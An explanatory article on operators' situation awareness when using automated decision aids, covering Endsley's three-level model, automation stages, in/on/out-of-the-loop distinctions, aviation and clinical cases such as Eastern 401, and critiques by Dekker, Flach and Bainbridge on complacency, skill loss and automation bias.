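# Situation awareness in operators of automated decision aids, and how requirements analysis shapes the interface

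## What is situation awareness, and what is a decision aid?

Situation awareness (SA) is a person's grasp of what is happening around them, what it means and what will happen next. The term is used in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, and it comes from aviation. By the usual account, American fighter crews returning from Korea and Vietnam used it for the ability that decided who survived air combat, which was to read an opponent's current move and anticipate the next a fraction of a second sooner. Mica Endsley, a human-factors engineer, gave the term its first formal definition in 1988. Researchers have since applied it to air traffic control, nuclear power plants, ships, hospitals and other work in which an operator, the person responsible for a decision or process, has to act on a situation that keeps changing.

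Many operators now use a decision aid, or decision-support system. This is a machine that does part of the work of making a decision, such as sorting through sensor readings, offering a diagnosis or recommending an action. An aid can improve decisions and still leave the person responsible for them less aware of what is going on, which is why the study of situation awareness and the design of interfaces have developed together.

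### The three levels

Endsley's definition, as quoted in the National Academies report *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), has three parts, called levels. Level 1 is the "perception of the elements in the environment" within some stretch of time and space. Level 2 is understanding what those elements mean, and level 3 is "the projection of their status in the near future".

Suppose a doctor in intensive care is watching a patient on the night after abdominal surgery. Over half an hour, the patient's systolic blood pressure has dropped from 120 to 95, the pulse has climbed from 80 to 115, and the wound drain has started filling with blood. A doctor who notices these changes has level 1 awareness. One who concludes that the patient is bleeding inside the abdomen has level 2. A doctor with level 3 also realises that within the hour the pressure will be too low to supply the kidneys and brain, and that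 finding a surgeon and opening an operating theatre will take most of that hour. Each level depends on the one below it but does not follow from it automatically. For example, a tired doctor may read all three signs correctly but attribute the fast pulse to pain.

Which elements are relevant depends on what the operator is trying to do. In a military example from the National Academies report, an air operations officer needs to know how the weather will affect flight patterns, while an army officer needs to know how the same weather will affect troop positions and supply vehicles. The information must also reach the person who needs it. If the nurse has seen the drain but the doctor who must decide has not, the team has the information but still lacks the awareness it needs. Endsley uses "situation awareness" only for the resulting state of knowledge. The attention and inference that produce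 it are called situation assessment.

### Four stages of automation

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, set out a framework for deciding which functions of a system to automate, and how far. It sorts automation by the step in the handling of information that the machine takes over. With the same patient, the four stages look like this:

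1. Information acquisition. A monitor filters the incoming readings and sounds an alert when the blood pressure falls below a threshold.
2. Information analysis. Software combines pressure, pulse, temperature and blood tests into a diagnosis, say septic shock, a failure of the circulation caused by infection.
3. Decision and action selection. The software recommends a treatment, in this case noradrenaline, a drug that narrows the blood vessels and so raises the pressure.
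4. Action implementation. An infusion pump delivers the drug and adjusts the rate as new readings come in.

The machine can do more or less of the work at each stage. At the third stage, for instance, it may list several treatments, recommend one, or go ahead with its choice unless the doctor objects. The stages are also partly independent, so a system can fully automate the diagnosis and leave the choice of treatment to the doctor, or the reverse. Researchers who want to compare whole systems combine the stage with the level, meaning how much the machine does there, into a ranking called the degree of automation.

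A decision aid works at the first three stages and leaves the final decision to the operator. A pump that sets its own rate is more than a decision aid, though hospitals and cockpits often combine both kinds of machine in one installation. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU's own privacy regulator, has pointed out that the boundary is not clear-cut. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes decision-support systems as ones that recommend without making the final decision, but warns the organisations that use them against concluding that nothing has been automated. Before a recommendation appears on the screen, the software has already selected the relevant data and drawn a series of inferences from them.

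The EDPS gives the example of a tool that police in Durham, England, introduced in 2017 to class suspects as at low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers still decided on custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the score. This alone does not prove that they deferred to it, since they would also often agree with a tool that was usually right. But it does show why "the human decides" is a poor description of how such decisions are made.

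### What awareness is not

A mental model is lasting knowledge of how a system works. A doctor who knows that blood loss lowers pressure, and that the pump takes its readings from a sensor in the patient's artery, has a mental model of the patient and the pump. Situation awareness is knowledge of the present state, such as knowing that this patient is bleeding and that this pump is now in automatic mode at a certain rate. The two are connected, because people interpret what they see using what they already know, but either can fail without the other. A doctor who understands the pump very well may not have noticed that a colleague switched it to automatic ten minutes ago.

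The division of work between person and machine can also change during operation. According to the National Academies report, this division used to be fairly fixed, so operators could learn it once and keep it as part of their mental model. When tasks pass back and forth, operators also have to keep track of who is doing what.

Workload is the demand that work places on an operator's limited attention. *Situational Awareness in the Commercial Aircraft Cockpit*, an analysis of airline crews, argues that maintaining awareness is part of the crew's workload, because keeping track of the aircraft, its systems and its surroundings takes active attention and inference. Reducing workload therefore does not automatically improve awareness. According to the paper, automation gave pilots fewer things to do but required more discipline and thought to oversee the functions that the aircraft now performed.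 A low workload may mean that the operator understands the situation and has attention to spare, or that the operator has stopped following it.

Situation awareness informs a decision but doesn't guarantee a good one. The doctor may understand that the patient is bleeding and still choose the wrong drug, or choose rightly but be too junior to summon a surgeon. A decision aid adds further reasons for failure. According to the EDPS, operators sometimes accept a recommendation because they fear the consequences of overruling one that later proves correct, or because they feel unqualified to challenge a system that handles specialised data. A better display of the patient's condition would not address either problem. Conversely, a badly informed operator can accept good advice, and the patient recovers.

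Situation awareness also needs to be kept separate from performance to avoid circular reasoning. Critics have long complained that investigators infer from an operator's mistake that awareness was lost, then cite the loss of awareness to explain the mistake. This criticism is sound against anyone who reasons that way, but it does not apply when researchers establish what the operator knew independently of what the operator did, then test whether the first predicts the second. Endsley's review of the literature found 47 studies in which it did, in fields that included military operations and aviation. These studies show that awareness can predict performance, but not how often it does, because the review included only positive and statistically significant results.

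### In, on and out of the loop

How closely an operator can follow events depends partly on the operator's place in the process, which the field describes as being in or out of "the loop". This metaphor has caused a good deal of confusion. In control engineering, a loop is a circuit: a sensor reads the state of a process, a controller compares the reading with a goal, an actuator makes a change, and the sensor reads again. Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018), in *The "Out-of-the-Loop" concept in automated driving*, trace one of the earliest uses of "out of the loop" to a 1972 patent for automated aircraft control, which described leaving the controller out and letting the computer direct the planes. *Humanwashing* (2026) objects that decision systems contain no such circuit. Information reaches a hiring decision, for example, from many different places, and nobody routinely expects the outcome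 to flow back to each of them. This seems right as a point about engineering, but the term has stuck and is usable if defined.

An operator in the loop must approve each action before it happens. An operator on the loop supervises a machine that acts by itself, and can intervene. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) describe the difference in causal terms. The first operator is a gate, because the process produces no output without their contribution, and the second is a switch, because they can stop or change an output that would otherwise go ahead. Baum and Laux note that one influential scale of automation treats the move from one role to the other as just another small step. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto it. If a machine chooses a patient's drug and the doctor is called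 away before responding, the patient gets no drug at level 5, but at level 6 gets the machine's choice once the time runs out.

One person can be in the loop and on the loop at the same time. Baum and Laux describe a car that asks its driver to confirm every lane change but picks its own route around traffic unless the driver overrides it. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for routing. The car's emergency braking happens too quickly for the driver to correct it in the moment.

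The term "out of the loop" describes what the operator knows. Operators are out of the loop when they no longer follow the automated task closely enough to detect a problem and take over in time. Merat and colleagues, a working group of researchers and car makers from Europe, North America and Japan, found that they disagreed fundamentally about what "the loop" was, and settled on definitions for driving that combine physical control with monitoring. A driver who steers and monitors is in the loop, while one who has handed over the steering but still monitors is on the loop. A driver who does not monitor is out of the loop, even while steering. By the group's definition, monitoring requires understanding how the situation will develop as well as looking at the road. The group treats the three conditions as regions of a continuum of engagement.

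A person can therefore be in the loop causally without being aware of the situation. A doctor who clicks "approve" on every recommendation without reading it is in the loop by Baum and Laux's definition, because nothing happens without the click, but would fail any test of awareness. Baum and Laux acknowledge that the right causal position is typically necessary for effective oversight but not sufficient. The organisation that installed the approval button can truthfully report a human in the loop even though it has no working safeguard.

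Other writers use these terms differently. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a study of recruitment, follows a classification in which "out of the loop" means that the system is deliberately designed without a human role, because people lack the expertise, local knowledge or reaction time the task demands. The National Academies report uses "on the loop" for operations that are too fast or high-volume for a person to be expected to catch an error before it occurs, though the person may still be able to switch off the automation or change how it behaves. Neither usage fits a supervisor who is meant to step in before harm is done, which is the role where awareness matters.

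### The world and the machine

A decision aid takes over some of the monitoring and analysis, but the operator must also keep track of the aid itself. Automation, as Parasuraman and colleagues put it, "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". Endsley's lecture slides, *Situation Awareness and the Future of Automation*, list what a person needs to know about an automated teammate: its current status, its ability to perform its tasks, the effect of those tasks on everything else, and what it will do next. The National Academies report adds the information that the system itself has.

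All three levels therefore apply to the machine as well. The doctor has to notice that the aid has diagnosed septic shock and that the pump is running on automatic. The doctor also has to understand that the software receives pressure, pulse, temperature and blood tests but nothing about the drain, so its diagnosis leaves out the one sign that clearly points to bleeding. Finally, the doctor has to foresee that the pump will raise the dose each time the pressure dips.

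Noradrenaline can hold the pressure up for a while even as the patient keeps losing blood, so a steady 110 on the monitor means something quite different with the drug than without it. The machine has changed the reading that the doctor uses to judge the patient. In such a case, the doctor can't follow the patient's condition correctly without also following what the machine is doing.

The EDPS cites two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019. Software called MCAS adjusted the aircraft's stabiliser automatically and sometimes pushed the nose down when the pilots did not expect it. They had little information about what MCAS was doing and inadequate training in it, and they hesitated or struggled to override it. MCAS acted rather than advised, so it was not a decision aid. But it made the same two demands on the crew, who had to work out what the aircraft was doing and what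 the software was doing to it.

To support situation awareness, designers first find out what an operator must perceive, understand and foresee to make each decision. They often do this through goal-directed task analysis, which is based on interviews about the operator's goals. They then design the interface to provide this information about both the aid and the world. Finally, they measure how much operators know when using the design, and revise it where that knowledge falls short.

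## How does an operator build and keep situation awareness?

Mica Endsley's 1995 model is still the most influential account of how people reach the three levels of awareness. It describes a cycle in which an operator notices part of what is going on, interprets it, projects how it will develop, decides and acts. The action changes the situation, so the operator has to look again. In the model, the operator's memory, goals and experience can help or disrupt this cycle, as can the job's workload, system complexity and interface design.

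The crash of Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 illustrates several parts of the model. On the night of 29 December 1972, the aircraft was approaching Miami when the green light that confirms the nose wheel is down failed to come on. The crew climbed to 2,000 feet, set the autopilot to hold that height and flew out over the Everglades while they worked on the light. Someone probably nudged the control column, which released the height setting, and the aircraft began to sink too gently for anyone to feel. It flew into the swamp, and about 100 people died. *Situational Awareness in Complex Systems* (Gilson, Garland and Koonce, 1994) lists the crash with Three Mile Island among the most publicised accidents to have resulted from a loss of situation awareness.

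### Attention and working memory

People can sense many things at once, but reading an instrument takes attention, which is limited. Operators therefore sample their displays, looking at one after another and trusting that nothing important will change on a display before they return to it.

On Flight 401, a chime sounded when the aircraft had strayed 250 feet from its set height. It came from the flight engineer's station, but the engineer had gone below to look at the wheel. The two pilots were busy with the light and gave no sign of having heard it. This is a missed cue, the simplest failure in Endsley's model, in which operators don't take in information that they could have perceived.

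An operator who notices something still has to combine it with other information. Working memory, which holds information in mind for immediate use, keeps only a few items and loses them within seconds unless the person rehearses them. A doctor who takes a call about one patient's blood count while writing a prescription for another may understand the result but forget it a minute later. Wickens (2015), in *Situation Awareness*, connects the division between working memory and long-term memory to how fast the situation changes. An air traffic controller can learn at the start of a shift which runway is open and rely on that for hours, but aircraft positions go out of date in seconds.

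### Recognising a situation from a few cues

Nobody could control a busy airspace by reasoning through every situation in working memory. According to Endsley, experienced operators recognise most situations instead. Along with a mental model of how the system works, they build schemata, which are stored patterns of its typical states. An operator can match a situation to a schema from a few cues, and then interpret it, anticipate what comes next and often recall a familiar course of action. A doctor who has seen many internal haemorrhages recognises one from the pulse, the blood pressure and the drain, whereas a student would have to reason from each sign to its possible causes.

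A schema also fills in missing information. Once the doctor has recognised a haemorrhage, they will assume that the patient's skin is cold before touching it. The three levels therefore need not come in strict order. A person can interpret a situation from very little data and then use that interpretation to decide which facts to check.

The same shortcut can lead people to interpret a correct cue through the wrong mental model. In August 2006, a regional jet at Lexington, Kentucky, lined up before dawn on an unlit runway half the length of the one the controller had assigned. The first officer had already mentioned that lights were out all over the airport, and as the aircraft accelerated he remarked that it was weird to have no lights. The captain agreed, and they continued the takeoff. The jet ran off the end of the runway, killing 49 people. The crew had noticed the missing lights, which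 should have alerted them that they were on the wrong runway but also fitted their belief that the airport's lights were faulty.

Air traffic controllers say they have "lost the bubble" when they no longer have any picture of the traffic. Lloyd Hitchcock, an air traffic control specialist, argued in the Orlando proceedings that having a faulty picture is far more common and causes far more trouble. He doubted that people are ever without some idea of the world around them. If he is right, the phrase "loss of situation awareness" is misleading, because the operator usually has a picture and sees no reason to look for another.

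### Goals, expectations and confidence

In Endsley's account, operators direct their attention in two ways, and good awareness depends on alternating between them. In goal-driven search, the current goal determines which mental model the operator uses and therefore where they look. In data-driven processing, something in the environment catches their attention and may change the goal. The Flight 401 crew stuck to one goal, fixing the light, and a chime did not bring their attention back to flying the aircraft. A doctor can make the opposite mistake by staying in data-driven processing all night, answering each alarm as it sounds, and may never work out what is wrong with any one patient.

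People find things faster where they expect them, but expectations also make it harder for them to see what is there when it differs from what they expect, as at Lexington.

Endsley also argued that operators' confidence in a piece of information affects what they do with it, so accurate awareness can still have no effect. While Flight 401 was losing height, the approach controller in Miami saw a radar reading of 900 feet for it. The reading was correct, but such readings were sometimes wrong for a moment, and he was not confident enough in this one to treat it as an emergency. He asked the crew how things were coming along, they replied that they would like to turn back, and neither side mentioned height. A wrong picture held with confidence is more dangerous, because it gives the operator no reason to check.

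### Projections go out of date

An operator has to predict the situation as well as understand it, because decisions take effect later. Suppose an aircraft is climbing through 20,000 feet at 2,000 feet a minute, and another at 27,000 feet will cross its path in five minutes. The controller calculates that the first aircraft will be at 30,000 feet by then, judges that the two will pass safely, and turns to other traffic. But the first aircraft is heavy, and its climb slows as the air thins. If it averages only 1,400 feet a minute, it will be at 27,000 feet when the other arrives.

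The controller read the situation correctly and made a sound projection, but it became false while their attention was elsewhere. Endsley's model therefore includes time in what the operator must know: how fast things are changing, how long remains before something happens, and so how soon to check a projection again. Wickens singles out level 3 (projection) as both important and difficult. An operator can check a perception by looking again, but can confirm a projection only by waiting, and by then it may be too late to act.

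### Awareness as directed action

Endsley uses the term "situation awareness" only for a state of knowledge, but other researchers at the time used it for the process of acquiring that knowledge, for a skill, or even for a sixth sense. Smith and Hancock (1995), in *Situation Awareness is Adaptive, Externally-directed Consciousness*, considered the choice between knowledge and process artificial. They drew on the psychologist Ulric Neisser's perceptual cycle, in which what people know directs where they look, and what they find there revises what they know. For Smith and Hancock, situation awareness is this whole cycle, so long as it adapts to what is happening and serves a goal outside the person.

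That goal comes from what they call a normative arbiter in the task environment. For a controller, the arbiter would be the rule for how far apart aircraft must stay. The pilots of Flight 401 were intensely conscious of a light bulb, but their task required them to stay at 2,000 feet, so by this standard they were not aware of their situation.

Much of this is compatible with Endsley's cycle, but the two accounts differ on a controller who cannot recite an aircraft's height but knows when to check it and where to look. On Endsley's definition, the controller's awareness is incomplete until they look. Smith and Hancock can count the well-timed look itself as awareness. Anyone who wants to measure awareness has to choose between these definitions, because the controller will lose marks on a test that requires recalling the height with the screen covered.

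### Awareness spread across a system

Stanton, Stewart and colleagues, in *Distributed situation awareness in dynamic systems* (2006), attribute awareness to the whole system rather than to the individual. They define it as "activated knowledge for a specific task within a system", and this knowledge may be held by people or captured by devices. On this view, each person or device has different knowledge, shaped by its purpose. Their knowledge has to be compatible but need not be the same, and giving everyone the same information may burden people with details they don't need. To study a system this way, analysts interview the people who work in it, list the pieces of knowledge that the task draws on, link them in a network, and mark who or what uses each piece at each phase.

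Flight 401 is a good case for studying the whole system. The cockpit altimeters showed the descent, the chime signalled it, and the radar in Miami displayed it. An analyst who studied only the pilots' minds would find a missed cue but overlook that the controller had the altitude reading the crew needed and no routine for passing it on.

Endsley rejected the view that awareness belongs to the system in *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings* (2015). She argued that displays and reports are sources of awareness but, as inanimate objects, are not aware of anything. If awareness belonged to the system, it would seem to be enough for the information to exist somewhere, even if the person making the decision did not have it. Her opponents reply that this misreads them, because what they call awareness emerges from how people and equipment work together and is not located in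 any single component.

The reply seems fair under the 2006 definition, which requires the *use* of appropriate knowledge. Nobody used the reading of 900 feet, so the awareness was inadequate by this definition too. But Endsley is right that the word "aware" can hide the step that failed. A radar screen can display a number without anyone taking in its significance, and if a theory defines both the screen and the controller as aware, it needs another way to distinguish displaying the number from understanding it.

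Some of the remaining disagreement is only about what counts as awareness. Airline pilots used to set small movable markers on the rim of the airspeed dial to show their landing speeds, so they could compare the needle with the marker without thinking about the number. A pilot who can't recall the landing speed may still fly it accurately. Endsley accepts that operators rely on such reminders but doesn't count them as awareness, whereas a distributed account does. Removing the markers would be a mistake under either definition.

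### Is "loss of situation awareness" an explanation?

The most persistent objection is to investigators treating situation awareness as a cause. In *Situation Awareness: Proceed with Caution*, Flach (1995) accepted the term as the name of a phenomenon, and thought that this use would prompt research into how system design affects performance. He warned that explanations become circular when awareness is treated as something inside the operator that causes behaviour. Dekker (2015), in *The danger of losing situation awareness*, repeats Flach's example, in which an operator's loss of awareness is blamed on complacency and is also the evidence of that complacency.

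In *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) argued more broadly that such concepts replace one label with another without breaking it down into anything measurable, that no evidence could prove them false, and that people stretch them to situations they were never meant to cover. They proposed studying characteristics of performance and putting less weight on inferred states of mind. Their main example was complacency, the supposed tendency to stop checking a machine that usually works, but critics have applied the argument to situation awareness as well.

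The charge about labels has some merit. In 1973, American accident investigators explained the loss of Flight 401 without mentioning situation awareness. They found that the crew had failed to monitor the instruments during the last four minutes because they were preoccupied with the landing-gear light. Saying that the crew lost situation awareness would have conveyed less. In the Lexington case, the investigators did use a similar phrase. They wrote that irrelevant conversation while taxiing had led to a loss of positional awareness, and that the crew had failed to use the available cues to check which runway they were on. Dekker cites this investigation as an example of circular reasoning, which is too harsh, because the conversation was on the cockpit recording and the investigators did not have to infer it from the crash. But the phrase about positional awareness adds nothing to the finding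 that the crew were chatting and did not check their runway.

Endsley's levels can make a finding of "loss of awareness" more precise by identifying the specific failure that explains it. The Flight 401 crew missed a cue, while the Lexington crew noticed one and misread it, and these failures call for different remedies.

The criticism that no evidence could count against the concept is weaker, because researchers who measure knowledge separately from performance could find that operators who know more do no better. After an accident, however, usually nobody has measured what the operators knew, and sometimes no operator survived to be asked, so an investigator who writes "loss of awareness" is often inferring it from the outcome alone.

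As evidence that the term is overused, Dekker reports that 85 percent of the Australian transport safety investigators' reports in 1996 referred to a loss of situation awareness. Some of those reports may have mentioned it without naming it as a cause, but a term that fits almost every accident does little to distinguish between them.

### What Endsley's replies settle

Endsley argued in a 2015 article that the criticisms rest on misunderstandings of her 1995 model. She replied that the three levels are not a fixed sequence, because a person's understanding also guides what they look for. She said the model is not static, since it includes a feedback loop through which operators gather information and act on their surroundings. She also denied that awareness resides only in working memory, as mental models and schemata contribute to it. Her replies succeed because the 1995 model includes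 each of these features. In the same year, Wickens agreed with her about these misunderstandings and strongly endorsed the concept's practical usefulness.

They do less to answer the objection that the model separates the mind from the world. Dekker complains that the model treats the mind as an imperfect mirror, which an investigator can always compare with reality afterwards and find inaccurate. Flach (2015), in *Situation Awareness: Context Matters!*, prefers to treat mind and situation as a single system, in which thought is a way of adapting to the situation's demands. Endsley says that her model is not strictly "in the head", and it does include the environment and the interface. But it still places awareness itself in the person, whereas her critics would start from the interaction between person and situation. Clarifying the model will not resolve this disagreement, because it is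 about what to study.

The mirror problem also arises in practice. Hitchcock pointed out that even altitude can mean height above sea level or height above the ground. A pilot at 3,000 feet above the sea may be only 600 feet above a hill. Which height the pilot ought to know depends on what the pilot is trying to do. Endsley's approach can handle this because it uses goals to determine which elements are relevant, but only if the analyst settles the list before anything goes wrong.

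Dekker worries that operators are blamed for losing situation awareness. He describes a criminal trial in which the prosecution said that an operator had "lost situation awareness" and had therefore been negligent in causing an accident that killed two people. He also cites a coroner's verdict on a 2007 bombing that killed three British soldiers in Afghanistan, which found that an American fighter crew had lost situational awareness and were looking at the wrong village. Finally, he imagines a lawyer questioning a doctor whose patient has died. The doctor did not know that the patient had reacted badly to the same combination of drugs 18 years earlier, in another state. The lawyer gets the doctor to accept the opening claim of a journal article Endsley co-wrote, that accurate awareness is integral to optimal performance, then asks whether the doctor's performance was optimal and whether the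 doctor knew about the earlier reaction.

None of this shows that the concept is false. Criminal negligence is a much older idea than situation awareness, and a prosecutor who could not use the term would find another. But Dekker has identified a real weakness in how people use it, because in hindsight they can claim that the operator should have known any fact that turned out to matter. Endsley's replies about the structure of her model do not address this problem, which comes from how a court or an investigator chooses the standard. It would be fairer to consider what a competent operator needed to know for the decision at hand, and whether the equipment made it available in time. If the old drug reaction was in no record that the doctor could open, the doctor's ignorance of it was due to the records.

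### What a designer would do differently

In *State-Of-Science*, Stanton, Salmon and colleagues (2017) review models of situation awareness in individuals, teams and systems. They conclude that no single approach suits every problem and that researchers should match the model to the problem. The choice of model affects where a designer begins. Flight 401 again illustrates the differences.

A designer who follows Endsley begins with the person making the decision. The pilots needed to perceive their height, understand that the autopilot was no longer holding it, and foresee when they would reach the ground. The display should show all of this directly, and the warning should sound where the pilots sit and be strong enough to interrupt another task. The ground proximity warning systems that American regulators required on airliners from the mid-1970s do part of this by using height and rate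 of descent to detect that the aircraft is closing on the ground, then sounding an alarm in the cockpit.

A designer following Smith and Hancock's account would look first at how the crew's cycle of checking broke down. The remedy might be a procedure that has one pilot only fly while the other deals with the fault, or a checklist that has the crew recheck the altimeter at set intervals. Displays would be easy to check quickly and often, and training would cover when to look as well as what the readings mean.

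A designer who treats awareness as distributed traces where the information about height existed and why it did not reach the pilots. The obvious gap was between the radar room and the cockpit. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, later added an alert to controllers' radar that warns them when an aircraft is too low, so they can tell the crew. Such a safeguard can disappear without the crew knowing. At Guam, the FAA had restricted the alert because it produced too many false alarms, and in August 1997 a Korean Air jet flew into a hill short of the runway without any warning from the controllers.

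## Why do operators lose awareness when they rely on a decision aid?

Operators who rely on a decision aid tend to check the situation less often and think less about what it means. The aid may also hide signs of trouble that they would have seen when working manually. Other tasks fill the time the aid saves, and the operators' skills fade from lack of use. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) described most of these effects in automated plants and flight decks.

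Bainbridge argues that designers who regard operators as unreliable try to automate them away. These designers leave operators the tasks they cannot work out how to automate, along with monitoring the automation and taking over when it fails. Operators need to understand the process well to do this work, and they used to gain that understanding by running the process. Bainbridge was writing mainly about machines that control a plant, but a doctor who approves a diagnosis produced by software is in a similar position, because doctors used to come to understand the patient by working out the diagnosis themselves.

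### Monitoring a machine that seldom fails

People are bad at watching for rare events. Bainbridge cites Norman Mackworth's vigilance experiments as evidence that even a highly motivated person cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. People in such experiments detect fewer signals as time passes but still detect some, so Bainbridge overstates the limit when she calls monitoring for unlikely faults humanly impossible. She concluded that an automatic alarm has to do it, but somebody still has to notice when the alarm stops working. One traditional remedy was to make operators copy readings into a log, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

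Operators also check less because checking rarely finds an error. Suppose a diagnostic aid is wrong about one patient in 1,000, and a doctor needs two minutes to check each diagnosis. If the doctor checks them all, other patients wait while the doctor spends more than 33 hours for every error found.

Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, use "complacency" for the excessive trust that operators easily develop in highly reliable automation, which makes them slower to detect its failures. Dekker and Hollnagel object that the label explains nothing, and it can also be unfair. Checking a reliable aid less often is reasonable. It becomes complacent only when the operator checks less than the aid's error rate and the harm from a missed error would justify. An investigator who knows only that the operator missed a failure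 cannot tell whether the operator was checking too little.

Kaber and Endsley give the example of a Northwest Airlines jet that crashed on take-off at Detroit in 1987, killing everyone on board except one passenger. The crew had not set the flaps and slats, the wing surfaces that allow an aircraft to fly slowly, and had not checked the settings. An automated warning should have alerted them, but it failed. Kaber and Endsley say the crew relied on the warning, but this is an inference, since the pilots died and may simply have forgotten the flaps. In either case, the warning was the only remaining safeguard, and nobody knew it had failed.

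Endsley's *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) describes an "automation conundrum": the more automation a system has and the more reliable that automation is, the less aware its operators are and the less likely they are to be able to take over. Researchers dispute how general this pattern is. Even where it holds, a more reliable aid can still be safer. Suppose an aid makes 100 errors in 10,000 cases and operators catch 80 of them, leaving 20. A better aid makes only 10 errors in the same number of cases, but its operators are less watchful and catch just two. Eight errors now get through instead of 20, even though operators catch a much smaller share of them.

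### Watching without working it out

An operator can look at every reading and still not understand the situation. According to Bainbridge, operators who run a process by hand keep in mind the results of their earlier predictions and decisions, rather than raw data, and can use them in later decisions. This knowledge takes time to build, so operators of manually controlled plants would sometimes come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over quickly from a machine has much less of this knowledge to base decisions on.

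In 1995, Endsley and Kiris published an experiment that helps to separate this problem from poor monitoring. Participants did a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to reach a recommendation. Their control ranged from working without the system to letting it make and carry out the decisions alone. At the levels in between, the system offered advice, acted with their consent, or acted unless they vetoed its choice. The system then failed, and the participants had to decide for themselves.

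Lower awareness was associated with slower decisions after the automation failed, and how much awareness people lost depended on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris also tested the levels of awareness separately and found that participants using automation still knew the facts in front of them (level 1) but understood less of what those facts meant (level 2). If participants had stopped looking at the display, they should have known fewer facts. Endsley and Kiris therefore concluded that the most likely cause was the shift from actively working out a decision to passively following one. This is an inference from scores on one laboratory task, but if it is right, eye tracking could confirm that operators are watching the display without detecting that they don't understand it.

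Bainbridge speculated that a very good display might have a similar effect. Research on memory suggested that people remember information better when they have to think about its meaning. If a display is so clear that operators can take in the state of the plant without thinking, they may learn little about how the plant works. She accepted that such displays help people react quickly.

Automation can lead operators to plan less or more, depending on the problem. In a simulator study that Bainbridge cites, pilots reported planning in less depth with the autopilot on when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, presumably because the autopilot was dealing with those conditions. In emergencies with the aircraft itself, they reported planning more with the autopilot on. The researchers suggested that it gave them time to think by freeing them from flying by hand. The effect on awareness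 seems to depend on whether the machine takes over work that would have helped the operator understand the problem or work that was getting in the way of understanding it.

### Signs that disappear

On 19 February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost power in one of its four engines over the Pacific. The uneven thrust pulled the aircraft to one side, and the autopilot kept compensating until it reached the limits of its control. When the captain disconnected it, the aircraft went into a dive and fell about 30,000 feet before the crew recovered. Valerie Gawron (2019), in *Automation in Aviation*, lists the case among accidents and incidents involving automation and comments that the autopilot had masked the approaching loss of control. A pilot flying by hand would have had to push harder and harder on the controls to keep the aircraft straight, and would have felt that something was wrong.

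Bainbridge had described this mechanism two years earlier. Automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by correcting for its effects, so nobody sees the trend until it is beyond control. She recommended that automatic systems fail obviously and also monitor the process they control for unusual movements. For the infusion pump that maintains a bleeding patient's blood pressure, that movement would be a rising dose of the drug.

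New equipment can also remove cues that nobody had recognized as information. In older cockpits, the two pilots' control columns moved together, so each pilot could see and feel what the other was doing. Gawron reports a survey in which 47 experts agreed that pilots are less aware of each other's inputs and the autopilot's when the side sticks are not coupled to each other or to the autopilot. Endsley distinguishes such unintentional changes in feedback from cases where designers remove information on purpose.

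A decision aid that does not control the process can still keep information from the operator by filtering it. If a hospital's software lists the ten patients at highest risk, a nurse working from that list will not see the eleventh. The list makes the nurse's work manageable, but a patient whom the software has wrongly scored as low-risk gets less attention than before.

### Attention goes to other work

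When a decision aid takes over one task, the operator has more attention available and may at first use it to follow the situation better. This benefit tends to disappear once other tasks compete for that attention. Hospitals and airlines rarely buy an aid to give staff more time to watch the same thing, so a doctor whose software reads the heart traces may soon have twice as many patients.

Operating the automation can itself compete for the operator's attention. Gawron quotes confidential reports by American airline crews. In one case, the crew missed a required altitude by 1,000 feet while the captain was busy programming the flight management computer. The same report includes the remark "No one looks outside." Another crew member admitted putting data entry ahead of situation awareness. These crews stopped watching the flight because they were attending to the automation, so telling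 them to pay more attention to the automation would not have helped.

Relying on automation can lead people to look at more information. Gawron describes a 1976 study of seven pilots making instrument approaches in a Boeing 737 simulator. When they flew by hand, they spent 73 percent of the time looking at the flight director, an instrument that shows the pilot how to steer. With the autopilot on, this fell to 50 percent and they looked at more of the other instruments. Gawron cites the study as evidence that people are poorly suited to monitoring automation for long periods. The evidence is weak because an approach lasts only a few minutes and a pilot who looks at more instruments may well be better informed.

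### Skills fade

Bainbridge wrote that experienced operators move a process to a new setting with as few adjustments as possible, and the output moves smoothly to the new level. Under an inexperienced operator, the output swings back and forth around the target. These skills deteriorate without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may perform like a beginner after taking over. Operators usually have to take over when something is wrong with the process, which is when they need more skill than average.

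Loss of skill also weakens awareness. If a plant's output starts to swing, out-of-practice operators cannot easily tell whether the plant has a fault or they have misjudged an adjustment. They also find it harder to recall how the process behaves. Bainbridge argued that people develop such knowledge by using it and seeing the results, and that classroom teaching without practice is a poor substitute. Approving hundreds of software diagnoses does not give a doctor the same practice as making them.

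Most operators who monitored automated plants in 1983 had learned the work by hand. Bainbridge warned that they were "riding on their skills", which later generations could not be expected to have. If so, an organisation that tests a new aid with its existing staff may overestimate how well people will supervise it in 20 years. She also thought the most successful automation might need the most investment in training, because it gives operators so few chances to practise.

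### Errors of omission and commission

Researchers use the term automation bias for two kinds of error. In an error of omission, the operator misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. In an error of commission, the operator follows wrong advice. Suppose a patient's blood pressure has fallen to 95, but the monitor sounds an alert only below 90. A doctor who takes the silence to mean that the patient is stable makes an error of omission. If the software then wrongly diagnoses septic shock, the doctor makes an error of commission by accepting the diagnosis and prescribing noradrenaline despite the blood in the patient's drain.

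The two errors can involve different failures of awareness. A doctor who waits for an alert may never have looked at the patient, while one who accepts the wrong diagnosis may have seen the blood and explained it away. More sensitive alarms might help the first doctor but would not help the second.

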